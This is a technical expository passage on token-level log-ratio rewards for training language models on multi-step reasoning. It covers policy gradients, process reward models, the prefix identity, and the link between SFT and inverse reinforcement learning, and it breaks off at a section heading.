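# Token-level reasoning rewards read from the likelihood ratio of two language models

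## Background: language models as policies, and rewards for single steps

A token-level log-ratio reward scores each token (a word or word fragment) of a text by comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to it. One model has had extra training, for example on worked solutions or graded answers, and the other is usually the same model at an earlier stage. The score is positive if the extra training made the token more probable and negative if it made the token less probable. Researchers use these scores to train language models on problems that take many steps, especially in mathematics, where grading only the final answer doesn't show which steps were good. Nobody has to grade the steps by hand, but it is less clear whether the scores reward good reasoning.

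### Text generation as a decision process

A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens it outputs one real number, the logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. With $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for a candidate next token and $\ell(s,a)$ for its logit,

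$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp \ell(s,a)}{\sum_{b}\exp \ell(s,b)}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit at one position leaves these probabilities unchanged. The probabilities therefore determine the logits only up to a constant at each position, which complicates reading a reward from the logits.

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour in terms of states, actions and rewards, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the usual translation to text, set out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $s_t=(x,y_{<t})$, the action is the next token, $a_t=y_t$, and the policy is the language model. The transition is deterministic because the next state is the current state with the new token appended. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model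 Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the action "is" changes the state "The color of the sky" to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then finishes the sentence. Generation stops at an end-of-sequence token or a length limit.

Describing a language model as a policy does not define a reward. The rules of a board game determine who has won, but appending tokens does not determine whether a paragraph is good. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe text generation as a decision process whose reward function is missing and must be constructed from data.

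Most of what follows uses log-probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A token with probability 0.5 contributes about −0.69 to this sum, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes about −4.6. No term is above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Producing a response takes one pass through the model per token, but Han and Hu note that a single pass gives the log-probabilities of every token in an existing response, which is why rewards of this kind take so little compute.

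### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a smaller set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ on those responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the updates of many training methods in one form, as a sum over tokens of a weight times the gradient of the token's log-probability. For SFT the weight is 1 for every token, so a stock phrase in a demonstration gets the same weight as the calculation on which the answer depends.

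In reinforcement learning the responses come from the model itself, a reward $R(x,y)$ scores them, and training raises the expected reward $J$. The basic method is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, which rests on the identity

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

In practice one samples some responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. This gradient estimate is noisy, so one usually subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward to reduce the noise. The expected gradient stays the same as long as $b$ does not depend on the response being scored. The extra term is $b$ times the expected gradient of the log-probability, which equals the gradient of the sum of all the response probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A common baseline is the mean reward of several responses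 to the same prompt. If four responses get rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two failures contribute nothing to the update without a baseline. With the group mean of 0.5 as the baseline, the successes get weight +0.5 and the failures −0.5. The group mean does depend on each response, since it includes that response's own reward. The leave-one-out baseline removes this dependence by averaging only the other three rewards, which gives weights of +2/3 and −2/3. Han and Hu show that the two estimates differ only by a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb.

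In both versions, every token of a response gets the same weight. If a solution has nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which tokens or steps were responsible for the success or failure. With a separate reward $r_k$ for each token $k$, the weight on token $t$ becomes the sum of the rewards from $t$ onwards, since a token cannot affect earlier rewards.

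### Outcome rewards and process rewards

In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) order rewards for reasoning by granularity. An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, where it scores the whole response. A process reward arrives at the end of each reasoning step, and a token reward arrives at every token. Pan and colleagues trace the credit-assignment problem to the sparseness of the outcome reward. The outcome reward can also give full marks to a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning.

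A process reward model (PRM) addresses both weaknesses by scoring each intermediate step, but it needs labelled steps to train on. The direct way to get them is to pay people to label them. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give PRM800K as the leading example, a dataset in which human labellers checked each step of many solutions. They describe such data as accurate but expensive and limited in scale. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes the cost of collecting human labels for single tokens at scale as prohibitive.

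Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labeller with sampling. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it as follows. Take a solution and cut it off after the step in question. Have a language model, the "completer", finish the solution $N$ times from there. Compare each final answer with the known correct one. The "soft" label for the step is the fraction of continuations that end correctly:

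$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number of continuations with the correct answer}}{N}.$$

The "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation ends correctly and 0 otherwise.

With $N=8$, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school word problems and 270,000 to competition problems. A five-step solution needs up to 40 extra continuations, so if solutions averaged five steps, the whole set would need up to about 17 million. They list this computation among the method's limitations, though they think it is still far cheaper than human annotation. The labels are also noisy. On 160 steps that they labelled by hand, the hard label matched the human label 86% of the time at $N=4$. Agreement fell as $N$ grew further, because more attempts give a bad step more chances of ending at the right answer. The method also measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, rather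 than whether the step is correct, so a false step that the completer usually repairs counts as a good one.

Even so, the step rewards helped. The starting model, Mistral-7B, solved 77.9% of the grade-school test problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 81.8% with an outcome reward model and to 84.1% with the step rewards. On the competition problems, the figures were 28.6%, 31.3% and 33.0%. These models are small by current standards and the margins are a few points, but the three results ranked in the same order for the second model they trained.

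Math-Shepherd needs a known final answer for every problem. Where one exists, an outcome reward is already available, and step labels are a refinement. Sun and van der Schaar point out that most tasks lack the rule-based checks possible in mathematics and code. A legal argument, a diagnosis or a proof in ordinary prose may have no final string to compare with an answer key, so a trainer can use neither an outcome reward nor sampled step labels. Feedback on the steps themselves is then most of what the trainer could hope for, and it is also hardest to get in these tasks. This is the main reason to want a step reward computed from the models' own probabilities.

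### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The idea that a reward might already be present in a trained model comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell turned this round in 2000: their paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the maximum-entropy version that Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, apply to language models, the problem is

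$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-H(\pi)-\psi(r).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is, and $\psi$ is a penalty that keeps the reward within bounds. The inner minimisation finds the policy that competes best with the expert under a proposed reward, and the outer maximisation looks for a reward under which the expert still compares well with that policy.

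The link between rewards and probabilities runs through two further quantities. The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward, including a bonus for randomness, that one can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The soft value $V(s)$ is the same expectation before the choice of action. With $s'$ for the next state and $\beta$ for the size of the randomness bonus,

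$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

The first equation splits the total future reward into the immediate reward and everything after it. The second is a softened maximum, which approaches the largest $Q$ as $\beta$ shrinks. The optimal policy is then $\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big)$. If two tokens have $Q$-values 2 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the soft value is about 2.13 and the policy picks the better token 88% of the time.

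This has the same form as the softmax, with $Q/\beta$ in place of the logits. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude in *From r to Q* that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though this reward need not be smooth or well-behaved.

Many different rewards explain the same behaviour, and potential-based shaping describes one large family of them. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state and add its change to the reward:

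$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this does not change the best policy. Along a response, the added terms cancel in pairs until only the potentials at the start and end remain, and the starting potential is the same for every response to a given prompt. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of change except rescaling can make a worse policy look best.

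Shaping preserves the best policy but can change the rewards of individual tokens. Take a response of three tokens with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and let $\Phi$ be 0 at the start, 0.8 after the first and second tokens and 0 at the end. The shaped rewards are 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The total is still 1, but most of the credit has moved from the last token to the first. Proving that a token reward leads to the right policy therefore doesn't show that it credits the right step.

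### Four sources of a log-probability reward

The methods at issue mostly share one formula. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the starting model or an earlier checkpoint, that is, a copy saved partway through training. The *tuned model* $\pi_{\text{tuned}}$ has had the extra training. The *token log-ratio* is

$$\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

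and multiplying it by a scale $\beta$ gives the token reward. The sum of these rewards from the start of the response to a given token is the *prefix score*. The methods differ in where the tuned model got its training.

- Demonstrations. The tuned model is the result of SFT on expert responses. Li and colleagues use a checkpoint from halfway through the same SFT run as the reference.
- Outcome labels. The tuned model learns only from marks that say whether each final answer was right, and its log-ratios then serve as step scores. This is an implicit PRM. PRIME is a reinforcement-learning method that keeps updating such a model during training.
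- Preference pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which a judge preferred one. Its loss falls as the summed token log-ratio of the preferred response rises above that of the rejected one, so it needs no separate reward model.
- A single model with no reference. The endogenous reward comes from the logits of one model trained on next-token prediction, by way of the resemblance between logits and soft Q-values.

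None of the four involves a person or program checking individual steps. Any information in the scores about a step's quality must therefore come indirectly, from the text or labels that shaped the probabilities.

### A sound step or a likely token

Li and colleagues give an example in which Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour for her first 40 hours in a week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and this week she worked 45 hours. The correct solution computes 40 × 10 = 400 for the regular hours and 5 × 1.2 × 10 = 60 for the overtime, for a total of 460 dollars. They changed the overtime line to 5 × 2.2 × 10 = 110 and the total to 510, then scored both versions with a log-ratio from demonstrations. The wrong digit in "2.2" received a low reward.

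The example fits two explanations. One is that fine-tuning on good solutions made the tuned model better at telling valid calculations from invalid ones. The other is that the tuned model copies the number just mentioned more often, a habit that fine-tuning on many worked solutions would also strengthen. The problem gives the figure 1.2 and the sentence just before the calculation repeats it, so this habit alone would lower the score of "2.2" without any sensitivity to arithmetic.

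A different correct solution could show whether a reward tracks soundness or what the training text made likely. Pay for all 45 hours at the regular rate is 450 dollars, and the overtime premium adds 5 × 0.2 × 10 = 10 dollars. The total is again 460 and every step is sound, but 0.2 appears nowhere in the problem and few demonstrations are likely to proceed this way. A reward that tracks soundness should not give the 0.2 a low score, whereas one that tracks what the training text made likely probably would, and it might also give a good score to a familiar phrase such as "Total earnings are" regardless of the number that follows.

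## What the ratio of two models measures

Some of what a log-ratio rewards follows from algebra alone. The ratio measures progress towards the right answer if the tuned model differs from the reference only in reaching that answer more often. If the tuned model instead copies another writer, the ratio measures how much the text resembles that writer's. Real pairs of models fall between these cases.

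Write $q_t$ for the prefix score after the first $t$ tokens of a response $y$ with $T$ tokens:

$$q_t=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}.$$

The score of a step is the sum of its token rewards, which equals the prefix score at the end of the step minus the prefix score at the start. The last prefix score, $q_T$, is the reward of the whole response, $r(y)$. With $\beta=1$, if the tuned model doubles the probability of the first token in a three-token step, leaves the second token's unchanged and halves the third's, the step scores 0.69 + 0 − 0.69 = 0.

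### The prefix identity

A prefix score uses only the tokens written so far, yet it also summarises what could follow. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved as their Proposition 3.1 that

$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is an exponential average of the reward over all the ways the reference model could finish the response. It is computed by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over these completions, then applying $\beta\log$ to convert back to the scale of the reward. High-reward completions count for more than they would in a plain mean.

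Yuan and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last token, but one can also treat all the remaining tokens at once. By definition $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. Writing $z$ for a completion of the prefix, the expectation is

$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{tuned}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}\sum_z\pi_{\text{tuned}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t}).$$

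The reference model's probabilities for $z$ cancel, and the remaining sum is 1. Taking $\beta\log$ of the ratio in front of the sum gives $q_t$. The argument requires that generation eventually stops, which a length limit ensures, and that the reference model gives nonzero probability to everything the tuned model can write, which the softmax ensures.

Rafailov and colleagues had derived a version for DPO earlier the same year. They start from a reward $r(s,a)$ and consider the best policy $\pi^*$ for it, with a penalty for departing from the reference. For that policy,

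$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s),$$

so the token reward is the original reward plus a shaping term, with the soft value $V^*$ as the potential. If the original reward arrives only at the end, adding up the tokens gives $q_t=V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(x)$ for every unfinished prefix, and here $V^*$ is the same exponential average over completions. Yuan and colleagues go in the other direction. They start from two models and define the reward as their log-ratio, which makes $V^*(x)$ zero and frees the result from DPO or any other training loss. Backward induction on soft Q-functions for text is older still, and appears in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018).

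The proof does not depend on what either model has learned. The identity holds for two models with random weights, and also for a tuned model that has learned false arithmetic, because its probabilities still sum to 1. The identity therefore guarantees that the score of a partial response is consistent with the scores the same two models give to finished responses, but not that those final scores are correct.

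The ratio defines a reward even when neither model was trained from the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) treat Meta's Llama 3.2 3B as if it were Google's Gemma 2 2B after training on a reward, and calculate what that reward would have been. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest. Llama was not trained from Gemma, so this reward describes a difference between the two models, not anything a trainer rewarded. Christian and colleagues also had to weight each log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities. Without the weights, junk tokens that neither model would write got extreme scores, because a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million gives the same log-ratio as a rise from 0.5% to 50%.

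Internal consistency is still useful. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *TreeBoN* that an ordinary reward model's score for the first third of a response correlated little with its score for the whole. They instead used weighted sums of DPO log-ratios to decide which partial responses to continue. However, the identity applies only to the unweighted sum, so it does not cover their weighted sums.

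Training on whole responses also doesn't fully determine the token scores. The rewards of all possible completions would determine every prefix score, but a training set has only a few responses to each problem. If a two-step solution must have a final probability ratio of 4, the steps can contribute factors of 4 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 4, with the same loss. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the local credits "only weakly identified" for this reason in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*.

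### A tuned model that has learned only to be right

Suppose the tuned model is the reference model conditioned on success. At every point it chooses each token as often as the reference does in those of its responses that end with the right answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,\text{right})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{right}\mid s)},$$

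where $P(\text{right}\mid s)$ is the chance that the reference model, continuing from $s$, reaches the right answer. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{right}\mid s)}.$$

The token log-ratio then measures progress as the change in the log of the chance of success. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate the same chance by sampling continuations, so this ideal ratio would supply that information without the sampling. It would also share their limitation that a false step receives only a small penalty if the model usually corrects it.

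The reference model's probability for the token cancels out, so a token isn't penalized for being rare. In the Eliza problem, the unusual token 0.2 would score about zero as long as the reference model finishes that kind of solution as reliably as the ordinary kind.

The formula builds on *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), which compares an action's probability given a later outcome with its ordinary probability under the policy. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the form above for tasks that have deterministic transitions and end in success or failure. Text generation also has deterministic transitions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) covers language models and notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses approximates the policy conditioned on success.

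Suppose the reference model starts a solution with step A or step B, each half the time. It reaches the right answer 80% of the time after A and 20% after B, so it succeeds half the time overall. Among its successful responses, 80% start with A, so the conditioned model chooses A with probability 0.8. The scores at $\beta=1$ are $\ln 1.6=0.47$ for A and $\ln 0.4=-0.92$ for B. The identity gives the same result for A. The probability ratio is $1/0.5=2$ for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, so the average over completions after A is $0.8\times2+0.2\times0=1.6$.

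Every correct response in the tree has the same total reward, $\ln 2=0.69$. The tokens after A add 0.22 and those after B add 1.61, because a solution that recovers from a bad start makes more progress after it.

The two first steps have an average log-ratio of −0.22 under the reference model. Zhu and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both show that this average always equals minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the reference. KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative, so a token drawn from the reference scores at or below zero on average, and a slightly negative score doesn't indicate an error. Rafailov and colleagues use the same fact to explain why log-ratios fall during DPO training. When developers first fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, the log-ratios of even those responses must fall on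 average.

The size of the ratio shows how much a choice matters. In Russo's example, a policy picks with equal probability between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities to 0.495 and 0.505, so the log-ratios are about −0.01 and +0.01, and the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%. In the tree above, conditioning raises it from 50% to 68%. Russo proves that the expected relative gain from changing a single choice equals the variance of the probability ratio under the original policy, which is 0.36 in the tree. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a related result for hindsight that conditions on every possible outcome, not only success. The average log-ratio then equals the information the action carries about the final return.

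Zhu and colleagues show that estimating progress directly is useful for crediting individual steps. They merged eight attempts at each task into a graph, estimated the chance of success at each state, and rewarded each step by the change in the logarithm of that chance, on top of the usual outcome signal. On a set of simulated household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 95.7% success, against 71.1% with the outcome signal alone. Their method does not compute a ratio of two trained language models, so the result is not evidence that such a ratio measures progress.

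### A tuned model that copies another author

Suppose the tuned model perfectly copies another author $E$, such as the people who wrote a set of demonstrations. The prefix log-ratio is then $\log \pi_E(y_{\le t}\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)$, the standard statistic for deciding which of two sources produced a text. If the two sources were equally likely beforehand, its sigmoid, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, is the probability that $E$ wrote the prefix. A stock phrase raises this probability if $E$ uses it more often than the reference model does, whether or not the phrase helps solve the problem.

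Any log-ratio divides exactly into an authorship part and a progress part. This split does not appear in any of the papers above, but it follows from adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,\text{right})$ and then applying Bayes' rule as before.

$$\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,\text{right})}}_{\text{authorship}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{right}\mid s)}}_{\text{progress}}$$

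The split still holds if any other tuned model replaces $E$, at any point from which the reference model can still succeed. The authorship term compares $E$ with the reference model in the cases where the reference is right, and it is zero everywhere only if the tuned model is the conditioned model from the previous case.

Suppose that $E$ starts with A 30% of the time and with B 70% of the time. The log-ratio for A is $\ln 0.6=-0.51$, the sum of −0.98 for authorship and +0.47 for progress. For B it is $\ln 1.4=0.34$, the sum of +1.25 for authorship and −0.92 for progress. The reward favours B, even though the reference model fails four times out of five after that step. This need not be a mistake, since $E$ may choose B more often because it can complete the solution from there. The authorship term therefore includes skill that the reference lacks as well as wording and habit, and the ratio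 alone cannot separate them.

The authorship term averages to a KL divergence on text by $E$, so its mean there is zero or positive, and to minus a KL divergence on the reference model's own correct responses, where its mean is zero or negative. A correct solution in the reference model's usual style therefore tends to lose reward because it differs from $E$'s style. Sampling completions before and after a step, as Math-Shepherd does, gives an estimate of the progress term. Subtracting that estimate from the log-ratio leaves the authorship term.

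### A ceiling on the score of correct answers

Since the tuned model's probabilities sum to 1, it can't make every correct response much more likely than before. If the reference model already gives most of its probability to correct responses, little is left to move to them. None of the papers cited here derives the resulting limit, but it follows from the average of a logarithm never exceeding the logarithm of the average. Let $p$ be the reference model's success rate on a problem, and average over its correct responses:

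$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\middle|\,\text{right}\right]\le\log\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{right}\mid x)}{p}\le\log\frac1p.$$

Only the conditioned model reaches the limit. If the reference is right 80% of the time, its correct responses have an average log-ratio of at most $\ln 1.25=0.22$. Yuan and colleagues use $\beta=0.05$, so the reward for a whole correct response averages at most 0.011, or less than 0.00004 per token in a 300-token solution. The limit matters for their method because they draw the training responses from the model they then tune.

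Few responses can score far above the average. The probability ratio averages exactly 1 over all the reference model's responses, right or wrong, so at most a fraction $1/c$ of them can have a ratio of $c$ or more. At $\beta=0.05$, a reward of 1 requires a ratio of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so at most about one in 485 million of the reference model's responses can reach that reward.

A single token's reward is also limited, because no probability exceeds 1. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.9, that token can gain at most $\ln(1/0.9)=0.105$. Yuan and colleagues note informally that a good step may be likely under both models and so earn little. They think this helps in reinforcement learning, because it avoids over-training on steps the model already takes, but hurts when one uses the scores to choose among finished responses.

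The log-ratio of wrong responses has no lower limit, because the tuned model can make them as unlikely as training requires. When the reference model is usually right, most of the gap in log-ratio between right and wrong responses must come from making the wrong ones less likely. The upper limit doesn't apply to text from other sources. A human demonstration that the reference model would almost never write can have a very large positive log-ratio, whether or not it is correct.

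### Reading the score as a probability

The sigmoid of a prefix score is implausible as the probability that a step is correct, although Gao and colleagues report that earlier work read it that way. Training on outcome labels encourages this reading because it commonly passes the response's reward through a sigmoid and fits the result to "right" or "wrong". But the ceiling keeps the rewards too small. A typical correct answer to an easy problem has a reward of 0.011, which gives a sigmoid of 0.503, so under that reading it would have about an even chance of being correct. If the reference solves a problem only 1% of the time, the average reward of its correct answers can rise to 0.23, which gives 0.56. For the average reward to give 0.95, the reference's success rate would have to be below 1 in $10^{25}$.

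In the ideal case, the score determines a probability through a different formula, $P(\text{right}\mid\text{prefix})=P(\text{right}\mid x)\,e^{q_t/\beta}$. The readings compare as follows for the tree, where the success rate before the first step is 0.5.

| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of success | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 × exp(log-ratio) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid of the prefix score, β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
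| Sigmoid of the prefix score, β = 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

No other tuned model would make the sigmoid correct in this tree. For the sigmoid to give 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, the prefix scores must be $\ln 4$ and $-\ln 4$, so the probability ratios must be $u=4^{1/\beta}$ and $1/u$. The reference assigns A and B equal probability, so the two ratios must average 1 for the tuned probabilities to sum to 1. But the average of $u$ and $1/u$ is above 1 unless $u=1$, and at $\beta=1$, for example, the tuned model would have to assign A a probability of 2.

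Gao and colleagues propose training every prefix on the final outcome, with the prefix's score divided by its length. They say the scores could be read as success probabilities in an idealised setting, but describe the scores their actual loss produces as discriminative and not strictly calibrated. Dividing by length does not change the constraint on the first token, so the tree rules out exact calibration at that token here too, provided the reference model writes the continuations.

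A score can still rank responses to the same problem correctly. Comparing scores across problems is riskier, because the maximum score rises with difficulty and a correct answer to a hard problem can score far higher than a correct answer to an easy one.

### The role of β

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the prefix score could be a better estimate of a step's value than sampled labels are. Their Proposition 3.2 places it between a mean and a maximum over the reference model's completions:

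$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r(y)\mid y_{\le t}]\;\le\; q_t\;\le\;\max_{y\mid y_{\le t}} r(y).$$

The inequalities are correct, since an exponential average is never below the plain mean or above the largest value. Yuan and colleagues identify the mean with Math-Shepherd's soft label and the maximum with the hard label. They expect the soft label to be too low because the model may fail to find correct solutions to hard problems, while the hard label is too high. They suggest that a score in between could reduce both errors.

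A value between two biased estimates can easily be worse than one of them. If the true chance of success is 0.30, the soft estimate 0.25 and the hard estimate 1, a score of 0.80 lies between the two estimates but is much further from the truth than the soft one. The soft estimate is also unbiased for the Q-value as Yuan and colleagues define it. They define it as the expected outcome reward, and the fraction of successful completions is an unbiased estimate of that expectation for the model that writes them. With a 5% chance of success and eight completions, all eight fail about two times in three, so the fraction is noisy, but it still averages 5%. It is too low only as an estimate of what a stronger model would achieve.

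The bracket also doesn't include the known answer, which Math-Shepherd uses to check completions. All three quantities in the bracket come from $r$, the log-ratio of the two models. Math-Shepherd's labels lie between 0 and 1, while the prefix score after B in the tree is negative.

In Proposition 3.2, the prefix score approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks, but this holds only if $r$ stays fixed while $\beta$ changes. Since $r$ is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, doubling $\beta$ with the two models fixed doubles the mean, the prefix score and the maximum. The prefix score therefore keeps its relative position between the mean and the maximum, and no choice of $\beta$ makes it a better estimate.

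The constant matters if the reward comes from outside, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The exponential average is then $\beta\log(1-P+Pe^{1/\beta})$, where $P$ is the chance of success. When $\beta$ is very large, it gives the true chances in the tree, 0.80 after A and 0.20 after B. At $\beta=1$ it gives 0.86 and 0.30, and at $\beta=0.05$ it gives 0.99 and 0.92, because when $\beta$ is that small, even a modest chance of success counts almost as much as certainty. The average may still be useful for ranking. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an exponential average of this kind was better than the soft and hard estimates at choosing among sampled solutions. That experiment supports the exponential average better than the bracket does.

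## Why next-token training can be read as inverse reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, but two papers from 2025 prove that its loss is also the objective of an inverse reinforcement learning problem. They conclude that a model trained to predict the next token has learned a reward for every token as well as a policy. The algebra is short and correct, but it determines only the policy, not the reward of any single token.

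### From rewards to Q-functions

Directly solving the maximum-entropy problem from the background section is slow, because each change to the reward requires a new round of reinforcement learning to find the best competing policy. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by searching over soft Q-functions instead of rewards. Its experiments used simulated robots and video games, not text.

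A soft Q-function determines both a policy and a reward. The policy is the softmax from the background section, also called the Boltzmann policy, so with $\beta=1$ its log-probabilities are $\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The reward comes from solving the equation $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$ for $r$:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s').$$

Garg and colleagues call this step from $Q$ to $r$ the inverse soft Bellman operator. The formula for the reward differs from the one for the log-probability only in that it subtracts the value of the state after the token instead of the state before it.

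Garg and colleagues prove that $Q$ functions and rewards correspond one to one. Their proof needs a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every step it lies in the future. Text of limited length doesn't need this discounting, because we can set the value after the last token to zero and compute $Q$ backwards from there.

### From Q-functions to the SFT loss

For a given reward, the best competitor's total of reward and entropy is the soft value of the prompt, $V(x)$. Take one demonstration with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, where $s_1=x$ and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished response. Its contribution to the objective is

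$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(x)-\psi(r).$$

Now add and subtract $V(s_t)$ in each term of the sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]+V(x)-V(s_{T+1}).$$

The values in between cancel in pairs, because the state after one token is also the state before the next. $V(x)$ cancels against the competitor's term, and $V(s_{T+1})$ is zero. Since $Q-V=\log\pi_Q$, what remains is

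$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_Q(a_t\mid s_t)-\psi(r).$$

Without the penalty $\psi$, this is the log-likelihood that SFT maximises, with the logits as $Q$. The equality holds for every $Q$, not only the best one.

We can also see this by looking at whole responses. When each token leads to exactly one next state, the probability of a response under the soft-optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of the response's total reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that work on deterministic problems often starts from this form. Finding the reward then means fitting a probability distribution to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is what SFT does.

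The 2021 paper by Garg and colleagues already contains most of the result. With a squared penalty and only stored demonstrations, its loss is the SFT loss plus a multiple of the average squared reward, so deleting the second term leaves the SFT loss.

### Two statements of the result

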